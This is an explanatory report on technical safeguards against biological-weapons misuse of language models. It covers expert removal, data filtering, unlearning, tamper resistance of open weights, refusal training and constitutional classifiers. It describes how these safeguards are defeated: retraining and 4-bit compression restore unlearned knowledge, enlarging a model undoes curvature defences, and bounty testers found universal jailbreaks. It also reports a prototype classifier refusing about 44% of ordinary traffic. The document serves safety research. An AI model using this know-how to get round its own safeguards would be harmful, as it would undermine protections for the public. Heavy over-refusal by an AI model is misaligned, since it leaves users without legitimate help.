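The methods of Shilov and Roland require training a new model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues adapted the idea for existing models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026). Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few of them to process each token. In two of the three models they used, the router chooses 8 of 256 experts.

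Jin and colleagues first find the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. They add copies of these to each layer as new experts and weaken the originals. They then continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text uses and changes only the old ones, while the router learns which experts to use for each kind. After training, the developer deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to clean up the hazardous knowledge that remains.

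The table gives each model's WMDP-Bio score as a percentage. Random guessing would score 25%. The last two columns show the scores after further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which the researchers had removed the life-science material.

| Model | Original | New experts deleted | Deleted and cleaned up | Further training with the experts put back, then deleted again | Further training without the experts |
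|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 |

Deleting the experts removed some of the knowledge, but all three models still scored above 60%. The clean-up accounted for most of the drop in scores. On Qwen3.5, the clean-up alone, with no experts moved or deleted, lowered the score to 41.6%, not far above the 32.4% from the full method.

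REX made a bigger difference after further training. The Qwen3.5 model that had received only the clean-up went back up to 78.8%, while the REX model reached 42.8% after the same training. The REX score stayed lower because the researchers put the new experts back during training, so that they absorbed whatever hazardous knowledge returned, and then deleted them again. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads it doesn't have the deleted experts. The last column is closer to that person's situation, and there the Qwen3.5 score rose from 32.4% to 63.0% without any biology in the training data. REX is therefore much better at protecting a model from its developer's own later training than from other people's.

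It also removed a good deal of legitimate biology knowledge. Jin and colleagues report that deleting the experts from Qwen3.5 lowered its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by less than 3 points, but the finished model scored 5.2 points below the original. Most of the loss was in biology and health, which is a serious drawback for a model meant to help doctors and researchers. In those subjects, the REX version of Intern-S2 scored 68.2%, while the version with only the clean-up scored 85.8%.

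### Does this work for larger models?

Larger models learn more from each example, so a few documents missed by a filter might be enough to teach them dangerous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a filter that misses a fixed share of documents would let through more than enough to teach the model as the training collection grows. But that evidence comes from documents that researchers planted to change a model's behaviour, which is different from learning a science from scattered fragments.

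Direct tests of filtering are more encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a harmless document may contain a dangerous passage. GPT-2, an early language model, had similarly learned some French from short quotations in English text.

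The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical tokens was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. For filtering whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one 30th. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering reduced biology scores only slightly. The classifier that labelled the tokens was good but far from perfect, so some labelling errors are evidently tolerable at this scale. Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters, both for filtering and for their removable modules.

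When Rathi and Radford tested resistance to tampering, they found that larger models needed less medical text, as a proportion of their original training, to regain the lost knowledge. Filtering still held up better than RMU, which could be undone in the largest model with one-thirteenth of the text needed to undo token removal. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training the model to do badly on the removed medical text. It argues that filtering may matter more in larger models, because a large model could have room to learn the medicine and still satisfy the training that opposes it.

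Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than any of these, and the nearest comparison at that scale concerns hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of the ability to exploit real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

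This is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", so it started with whatever K3 had already learned. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security material from two later stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. Nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. Its hacking ability came from broad training that included security material, and most of that ability remained after Moonshot removed the material from the later stages.

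Biology may be easier to filter than hacking in one respect. A model can become better at hacking without reading about it, by practising programming and testing within seconds whether its code works. It can't learn a particular virus's behaviour this way, because somebody has to do the experiment and write down the result. A model that wasn't trained on that result may be unable to work it out.

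But dangerous knowledge includes more than isolated facts. A model can work out some of it from general principles, and can learn planning and troubleshooting from harmless science. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some training text improves an ability without containing any of the knowledge the filter is meant to remove. Their models, and those of O'Brien and colleagues, were also too small to do much reasoning. A frontier model can work on a problem for hours, so a small model's failure to fill the gaps in its knowledge is little evidence that a frontier model would fail too.

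## Removing knowledge from a finished model, and models with public weights

Data filtering has to happen before training. If tests reveal dangerous knowledge in a finished model, the developer can train a new model on filtered data, which may cost many millions of dollars, or try unlearning. Unlearning changes the trained weights so that the model no longer shows the knowledge. Computer scientists first developed it for privacy, so that a company could delete someone's data from a model without training it again. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied it to weapons knowledge. They hoped that an attacker who jailbroke an unlearned model would find no such knowledge to extract.

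### How unlearning works

The developer collects two sets of text. The forget set covers the dangerous subject, and the retain set covers what the model should still know. When a model reads a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, h, which later layers build on. RMU, the standard method that several earlier experiments used for comparison, trains the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

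mean over the forget set of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × mean over the retain set of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here u is a random direction, c is a fixed length, and h₀ is the list that the original model produces for the same token. The double bars with the exponent mean squared distance. The forget term pulls the activity for every dangerous passage towards the same meaningless point, c·u, so the later layers get little usable information. The retain term penalises any change in how the model processes ordinary text. If α is too small, the model loses a lot of other knowledge, and if it is too large, the dangerous knowledge remains.

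Other methods work on the model's predictions. Gradient ascent reverses training to make the forget set less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers this probability, but its updates shrink once the text is much less probable than it was under the original model.

### What a low score means

Li and colleagues built the WMDP questions to score methods like these. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge itself, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The original paper counts 4,157 questions, but *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public set. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) breaks that down into about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A good unlearning method lowers the WMDP score to near the 25% expected from guessing and leaves scores on general tests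 such as MMLU unchanged.

Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. This is a sensible inference for a model that nobody has trained to do badly on the subject. After unlearning, though, a low score may mean either that the knowledge is gone or that it is still in the weights and the model fails to use it.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a test that helps show whether unlearning has removed knowledge or only hidden it. They unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on 80% of them, and then asked about the other 20%, which overlapped with the rest as little as possible. If the knowledge were gone, the retraining should help very little. On biology questions, RMU lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 64.0% to 26.7%, and the retraining brought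 it back to 49.8%, so most of the missing knowledge had evidently remained in the model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly found that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does.

Hidden knowledge is a much bigger problem once a model's weights are public. When the model runs only on a company's own servers, outsiders can't freely retrain it, and they face other barriers.

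### Any prompt and any alteration

Anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor conversations or close the user's account. The user can leave out any classifier that screens answers, as well as the checks in domain certification and consensus sampling. The only remaining protection is in the model's weights, and the user can change the weights too.

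Let θ stand for the weights and a(θ) for the weights after someone has altered them. The requirement for a hosted model was P(F | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x. For an open-weight model it becomes

P(F | x; a(θ)) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every alteration a.

No model can meet this requirement as written, because an attacker could replace all its weights with those of a more dangerous model. If no such model exists yet, someone with enough computing power, data and skill can train one. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, therefore count only the alterations an attacker can make within a budget, B. Developers who release a model's weights can make the removed knowledge difficult to recover, but not impossible.

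### A test of three requirements

Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, looked for a method that would remove a chosen ability from a finished model, withstand attempts to restore it, and leave related skills intact. They tested methods on models of 67 million to 8 billion parameters, using geography, the programming language Perl and other harmless subjects as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. None of the methods met all three requirements.

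Proud and Fram trained two models to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 test questions. When the models only had to recognise the right answer among a weaker model's suggestions, they picked it 90.8% of the time if it was there, compared with 96.2% for the original model. Over all 159 questions, though, they did no better than the weaker model's own majority answer, which makes this weaker evidence against the defence. RMU gave clearer evidence that a model can still recognise answers it struggles to produce. In the eight runs that edited the model most deeply, it became much worse at completing statements with the right answer but still recognised every one. Those edits also damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram allowed.

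The Perl experiments show how hard it is to remove a skill cleanly. When RMU edited every layer, the share of Perl problems that the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which made it hard to stop at the right moment. In three of five later runs, the model lost too much skill in Bash, another programming language, before it had lost enough Perl. In all five runs that edited a single layer, the measured damage to other abilities stayed within the limits that Proud and Fram had set, but each model regained at least half of the lost performance after training on just eight examples.

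Proud and Fram also tried four ways of locating the knowledge first and deleting only that part, but none was clearly better than editing without locating it. They conclude that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Their models were small and their attacks limited, but larger attacks would only have made the results worse. The experiments don't show whether weapons knowledge is easier to isolate than knowledge of Perl, which shares a great deal with other programming languages. That seems unlikely, because dangerous biology overlaps so much with medicine.

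### Knowledge that returns under compression

Unlearning can weaken even when nobody is attacking it. People often compress a model before running it, by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Each weight then has to take one of 16 levels, so a small change may disappear when the program rounds it. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that the changes made by common unlearning methods were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between levels. They measured the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

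| Method | WMDP-Bio before compression | WMDP-Bio after compression | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | Not tested | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| MANSU, the researchers' own method | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Gradient ascent removed about 50 points of biology knowledge, and compression restored 5 of them. The largest recovery in the study was on cybersecurity questions, where another model regained 13 points, half of what SimNPO had removed. Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because if it had erased nearly every change, nearly all of the knowledge should have come back.

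MANSU identifies the layers that contribute most to the dangerous answers and makes each change large enough to survive the rounding done in compression. The model stayed useful, and compression slightly strengthened the unlearning. But its score of 39% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The two methods that did reach the level of guessing ruined the model, because its score on MMLU, which also has four options per question, fell to about 25% as well.

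### How far can a developer slow retraining?

If retraining can restore the knowledge, a developer might at least try to make it slow. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, first measured how well existing protections do this. They retrained protected models and counted the steps until each one passed 60% on WMDP-Bio. These are averages over three runs at one of the training settings they tried:

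| Protection | Score at the start | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 46 |
| TAR, which trains a model to resist tampering | 29.0% | 66 |
| Filtered training data (O'Brien and colleagues) | 40.8% | 126 |

The filtered models had resisted 10,000 steps of retraining in their creators' tests. The creators retrained them on documents, whereas this test used WMDP-Bio itself, so some of the quick gain may have come from practice with that kind of question. Scores also aren't comparable between studies. An unmodified Llama 3.1 model of this size starts at 48.2% here, 64.0% in Xiao and colleagues' tests and 76.3% in Sadhu and colleagues'.

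Rosati and colleagues then worked out what a defence of this kind could achieve. Training moves the weights in small steps towards values that give a lower error, rather like walking downhill in fog. In a narrow valley with steep sides, a long step lands on the opposite slope, so the steps have to be short. Mathematicians measure the steepness of the sides by the curvature, L. For well-behaved problems, the best standard method is guaranteed to finish within about

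√(2LD² / e) steps,

where D is the distance to the target weights and e is the error that remains. Making L a hundred times larger multiplies this number by ten. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, add an important caution about guarantees of this type. They limit how long training can take, but training may still finish much sooner.

Rosati and colleagues found a way to raise the curvature without noticeably changing the model's answers. When the defence was strong enough, ordinary retraining made the model break down instead of relearning. They then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it, along with a broad class of similar ones, by making the model larger. The overhead grows only in proportion to the model's size. In a test on a small model, the attacker needed about 4 times as many parameters against one strength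 of the defence, and 10 times as many against a version a hundred times stronger. The researchers conclude that such methods can help prevent accidents and deter people with few resources, but offer little protection against a well-funded adversary.

A second proof covers the case where filtering or unlearning works perfectly. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) construct a model that contains no information about the forbidden answers, yet learns them in a single training step. A model's lack of knowledge therefore protects against prompts that don't supply that knowledge, but does not in general guarantee protection against an attacker who has the right material to train it on.

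The same paper retested O'Brien and colleagues' models. The filtered model learned faster after a change that took little compute and didn't alter its answers. With the change, it scored 69.3% after 293 training steps on the questions it had trained on, compared with 58.5% without the change and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering. That goes further than the results, which come from three runs of a short attack. On questions that the models hadn't trained on, the filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so filtering may add some resistance. The experiment does show that slow recovery in one test is weak evidence of slow recovery in general.

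### Defences that report improvement

Nguyen and colleagues' method, BECON, both changes the curvature and reduces how much the model gains from each step of harmful training. They added it to NPO and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on biology questions from WMDP. After three passes through the retraining data, accuracy rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone but stayed at 26% with BECON. In a test with 60 training examples, accuracy reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON.

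Retraining on sixty examples is a very small attack. Nguyen and colleagues also tested BECON on general harmful requests with much more retraining. The share of harmful answers was 1% after 5 passes through the data, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. They acknowledge that BECON slows harmful training but doesn't prevent it.

Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes broad patterns of activity that many texts share, and that retraining quickly restores these. Their method concentrates on the less common patterns. In its best combination with other techniques, it lowered the biology score to 22.8% and MMLU by less than a point. Retraining on 80% of the forget set raised the biology score only to 26.4%, far below the 49.8% that RMU returned to under the same attack. These results cover only the attacks that Xiao and colleagues chose.

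Resistance to one kind of attack often does not carry over to another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that methods which train a model against tampering have each used only a narrow class of attacks. For example, Proud and Fram trained models to resist one way of stripping out refusals. The models kept at least 88.8% of their refusals under that attack, but lost most of them within eight steps of ordinary retraining.

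### What would restoring the knowledge cost?

O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 if each processor rents for $3 an hour. Training the same model from scratch used about 1,800 times as much text, which would cost about $190,000 at the same speed and price. A safeguard that raised the cost of recovery above this figure would add no further protection, because an attacker would train a new model instead.

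The ceiling also drops as hardware and training methods improve. If the cost of training falls by a factor of four each year, a safeguard would need to cost $640,000 to defeat today for recovery to still cost $10,000 in three years. That is more than three times the cost of training this model from scratch. The ceiling is much higher for the largest models because they cost far more to train. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models need proportionally less text to regain what filtering removed, so the cost of recovery may not rise as fast as the cost of training.

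An attacker also has other ways to get the same knowledge:

| Route | Main cost | Main drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a protected open-weight model | About $100 of computing in the example above | Needs suitable training text, and may recover only part of the knowledge |
| Train a new model | About $190,000 for a model of the same size | Needs a great deal of data and skill |
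| Use an open-weight model with weak safeguards | Little beyond the hardware | The model may know less |
| Jailbreak a hosted model | From nothing to weeks of expert work | The company may notice |
| Search journals and libraries | Time | Sources conflict, and nobody helps when an experiment fails |

Raising the cost of recovering removed knowledge from $100 to $1 million doesn't hinder an attacker who can get the same answers freely from another public model of equal ability. In the BioTIER tests, the best open-weight model refused less than half of the sensitive prompts. Strong safeguards therefore matter most on the most capable open models, and only until another developer releases an unprotected equivalent.

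One person who retrains a model to recover the removed knowledge can also share the result with everyone else. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policymakers, points out that versions of open models without their refusals are already free to download. A novice who could never do the retraining may only need to find a copy.

### Should developers release the weights?

The first argument for open weights is that they give users control over the technology. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. A university or a small country can build on it without worrying that a foreign company will raise the price, change the model or cut off access. If only a few companies hold the best models, those companies decide which questions scientists may ask, and the reported blocks on CDC researchers during an outbreak suggest how harmful that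 can be. Open weights also make safety research possible. Nearly every experiment in this section depended on models that anyone could download, and outsiders used them to find flaws that the developers' own tests had missed.

Supporters can add that the danger is still uncertain. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with language models did not complete the core tasks more often than novices with only the internet. A release should be judged by how much it adds to the models and publications people already have, which is probably very little for most releases. Refusing to publish then gives up definite benefits to prevent a harm that an attacker could cause anyway.

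The main argument for withholding weights is that a release is permanent. A company that discovers a jailbreak in a hosted model can block it the same day, suspend the account and look for other cases of the same flaw. If someone finds a way to restore dangerous knowledge in an open model, every existing copy stays vulnerable. The developer therefore has to be right about future attacks as well as present ones, and about what the model can do after others train it on specialist data or connect it to better tools. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, so it can't settle what later attacks or modifications will make possible.

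Millions of people may benefit from a release, but a single successful attack with a contagious pathogen could kill a great many people who had no say in it. Most of the benefits don't require publishing the most dangerous abilities. Developers can release models trained on filtered data, offer the full version to approved scientists on their own servers, or wait until vaccines, DNA screening and other defences have improved. Waiting six months would hold researchers back somewhat, but they could still get the model later, and developers can't recall a model once they have released it.

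Both sides have good arguments, and which is stronger depends on the model. There is little reason to withhold a model on biological grounds if it can't give meaningful help even after determined retraining. If the developer can't rule out such help, current unlearning methods are too weak to justify releasing its weights. The argument that a similar model is already public supports later releases, but not the first one.

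Proud and Fram believe that open models haven't yet reached the level at which removing knowledge from the weights becomes critical. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's precaution in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices. *The Open-Weight Problem* estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about three months, while Xiao and colleagues cite six to twelve months. By any of these estimates, open models had matched Claude Opus 4's general ability by the middle of 2026. This doesn't prove that they are dangerous, since general ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology. But a developer who releases a comparable model now needs evidence from tests on altered copies, as well as the original, that it can't give such help.

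## Training refusals and screening answers as they are written

A company that keeps a model's weights private runs the model on its own servers, so it can check each prompt as it arrives and each answer as the model writes it. Developers added these checks to refusal training, the older method, because that training makes dangerous answers less likely but leaves the knowledge behind them in the model.

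### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

After training a model on examples of refusals, developers usually have it write its own answers and reward the good ones. A common version of this reward step adjusts the model's probabilities, p, to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ stands for the probabilities before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the penalty for moving. If the training worked perfectly, the odds of a forbidden answer against a refusal would become

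new odds = old odds × exp(−Δ/β),

where Δ is the extra reward for refusing. If Δ is ten times β, the odds of the forbidden answer fall by a factor of about 22,000.

Training lowers the odds of a harmful answer only on prompts where the model has learned that refusing earns more reward, so attackers look for prompts where it hasn't. The formula doesn't reward the model for forgetting what it knows, and the penalty discourages any change that the rewards don't require. Training also rewards the model for answering legitimate questions, which require much of the same biology.

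OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles difficult unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But refusal training does little by itself against people who are trying to beat it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested several versions of a Claude model on a random sample of prompts that people had written to attack it. A version without refusal training gave a forbidden answer to about 16% of the prompts, and the ordinary version to about 14%. Adding a classifier that screened prompts cut this to 2%, and adding a second that screened answers cut it to 0.5%.

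The comparison is biased against refusal training, because the attackers were working against a model that already had it and had good reason to drop prompts that the model refused. Even the unprotected version scored low, probably because many attackers had changed their questions so much that the answers no longer revealed much.

### The first constitutional classifiers

Few people ask a chatbot for a biological weapon, so a developer has few real examples to train a classifier on. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic generated examples from a constitution, using a language model without refusal training. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model generated further attacks. The researchers also added harmless prompts from contractors to teach the classifiers what not to flag. Larger classifiers, more training data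 and more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection.

The first system had two separate screens. The input classifier checked the prompt. The output classifier checked the answer and gave a new score after every token, so that it could stop a dangerous answer partway through. Its training minimised

λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ L(y, pₜ).

The label y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that y is 1. The penalty L is −ln pₜ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. The first term, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for predicting text badly, and it helps keep training stable. The system can't restart an answer after stopping it, so the researchers gradually replaced pₜ during training with the highest probability reached so far.

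Anthropic published results for two versions of this system. The first was a prototype that covered all CBRN weapons. In a bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No single attack answered all ten, even at half the detail of an unprotected model. One report seemed to succeed because a fault in the surrounding software could send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which no commercial service could accept.

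The second version covered chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. On a large set of automatically generated attacks, the success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the rise in refusals, 19 more in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, and when Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to all CBRN weapons, it refused about 1.74% of production traffic. The well-known figures therefore understate how much traffic a wider screen refuses, and none of them measures biology alone.

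An attack success rate of 4.4% is also an average over a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't measure the worst case. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on most or all forbidden questions. Anthropic says the demonstration made attacks easier than they would be in practice, because a grading program showed participants when an answer was good enough and the company didn't update the classifiers during the week.

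### Reading the prompt and the answer together

The separate screens could miss a harmful exchange if the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with one exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then keeps checking the answer alongside the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about output filters does not cover this new system.

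In Anthropic's tests, attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design over 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. A weakness was serious if an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Four of the 13 attacks and one of the 2 got answers to all eight questions.

The exchange classifier took about 50% more computation to run than the older pair, because a larger model now had to check every answer. The researchers reduced this with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses a little more computation but doesn't block anyone, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive.

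To see the saving, let c be the cost of running the second classifier on all traffic. The first classifier was about a third of the size, and it escalated about 10% of exchanges, so the total is

c/3 + c/10 ≈ 0.43c.

The first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of the remaining computation. Greatly reducing it would therefore save far more than further improving the second stage.

### A probe on the model's internal activity

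The model already does a great deal of calculation to produce an answer, and a probe reuses the results. As the model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers. The probe joins these lists into one long list, ψₜ, and calculates

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

The dot means that the program multiplies each number in ψₜ by its weight in w and adds up the results. The score zₜ can be any number, and the second line converts it into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. Training changes w and b but not the language model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a fairly large open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations a token, roughly 1/20,000 of the 8 billion needed by a small separate classifier.

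A simple probe gives too many false alarms, because one odd token can produce a high score. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the score over the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, with m = M

Averaging scores over 16 tokens worked best in tests. Suppose 15 tokens in a row score −4 and the next scores 12. Without averaging, that last score would raise the probability of harm to over 99.99%. The average score is −3, which gives a probability of about 5%. In live use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight serves the same purpose and uses less memory.

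The other difficulty is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Imagine two answers that start with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one becomes dangerous. If every token counts equally, the training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, since half of the examples that begin this way have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the penalty at each token by

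wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores, and the researchers set it to 1. (These weights are separate from the w inside the probe.) If the averaged scores at four points in a harmful answer are −4, −3, 2 and 4, the weights are about 0.0003, 0.0008, 0.12 and 0.88. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score at almost no penalty, as long as it gives the dangerous part a high one. In a harmless answer, the same weighting puts nearly all of the penalty on the worst false alarm, which is appropriate because a single alarm is enough to stop the answer.

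Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. It missed about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe did worse when it used fewer layers, or when the researchers left out either the averaging or the weighting. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers, which is a drawback in biology.

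Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the Haiku classifier had less overlap in their mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a model's internal activity is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final answer. That may be right, but the test on old attacks can't show it, because nobody had designed those attacks to beat a probe.

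### Four systems compared

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on a combined score, 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with its three predecessors:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
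|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output screens | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The overhead figures fit the calculation above. If 0.43c is 27.8, then c is about 64, and a probe that needs almost no computation and escalates 5.5% of traffic should add about 3.5. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the computation used to run Claude Opus 4. The extra computation is therefore no longer a good reason for a large developer to leave out this kind of screen.

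Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for a different classifier in a small sample. The new paper's own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

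People attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours, in about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious weakness. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. This is the best record of the four systems, but one discovery is too few to estimate the discovery rate precisely. The comparison is also inexact because the systems protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds.

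According to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. No attack from the programme itself had answered all of the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. The number of weaknesses found therefore depends on the testers as well as the system. The classifiers make a forbidden answer harder to get, but neither paper proves that they work against every prompt.

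### What a flag rate of 0.05% means

Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to measure how often it would refuse. At the resulting rate of 0.05%, ten million exchanges produce 5,000 flags. How many of the flags are correct depends mainly on how common misuse is. If a fraction m of exchanges are misuse, the screen catches a fraction d of those, and it flags a fraction f of all traffic, then

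share of flags that are correct = m × d / f.

Anthropic doesn't know m, and nobody else does either. The table assumes that the screen catches 90% of misuse:

| Misuse | Cases in ten million exchanges | Cases caught | Correct share of the 5,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.9 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 18% |

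Even in the last row, more than four in five flags fall on innocent people. This is tolerable if a flag only blocks an answer, but closing an account or calling the police needs more evidence than a single flag. A service with a billion exchanges a day would produce 500,000 flags a day, and checking them by hand at five minutes each would take more than 5,000 people working eight-hour days.

### Filtering by topic and switching to a weaker model

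OpenAI built a different first stage for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier checks only whether the content is about biology, and if it is, screening that uses more compute follows. OpenAI's second stage is a reasoning model, which works through whether the content is dangerous before giving a verdict.

Recognising biology is easier than recognising danger, so a first stage that filters by topic should miss fewer dangerous exchanges, but it also sends every harmless biology question to the slow second stage. Anthropic's probe screens for harm directly, which sends fewer harmless questions to the second stage but makes the first stage's task harder. In either design, the second stage never examines exchanges that the first stage doesn't flag. If each stage catches 95% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, the whole system catches about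 90%.

Anthropic added its own topic screen when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its older classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research and models had become better at real scientific tasks. The new classifiers cover most of biology and chemistry, as well as cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model. When they detect one of these subjects, a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the service tells the user. The narrow classifiers remain in place alongside the new ones, according to Anthropic's Fable 5 system card.

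Switching models makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic can therefore flag a much wider range of requests than it could if every flag meant a refusal. At launch, the new classifiers triggered in just under 5% of sessions across all subjects, which is more than most services could refuse outright.

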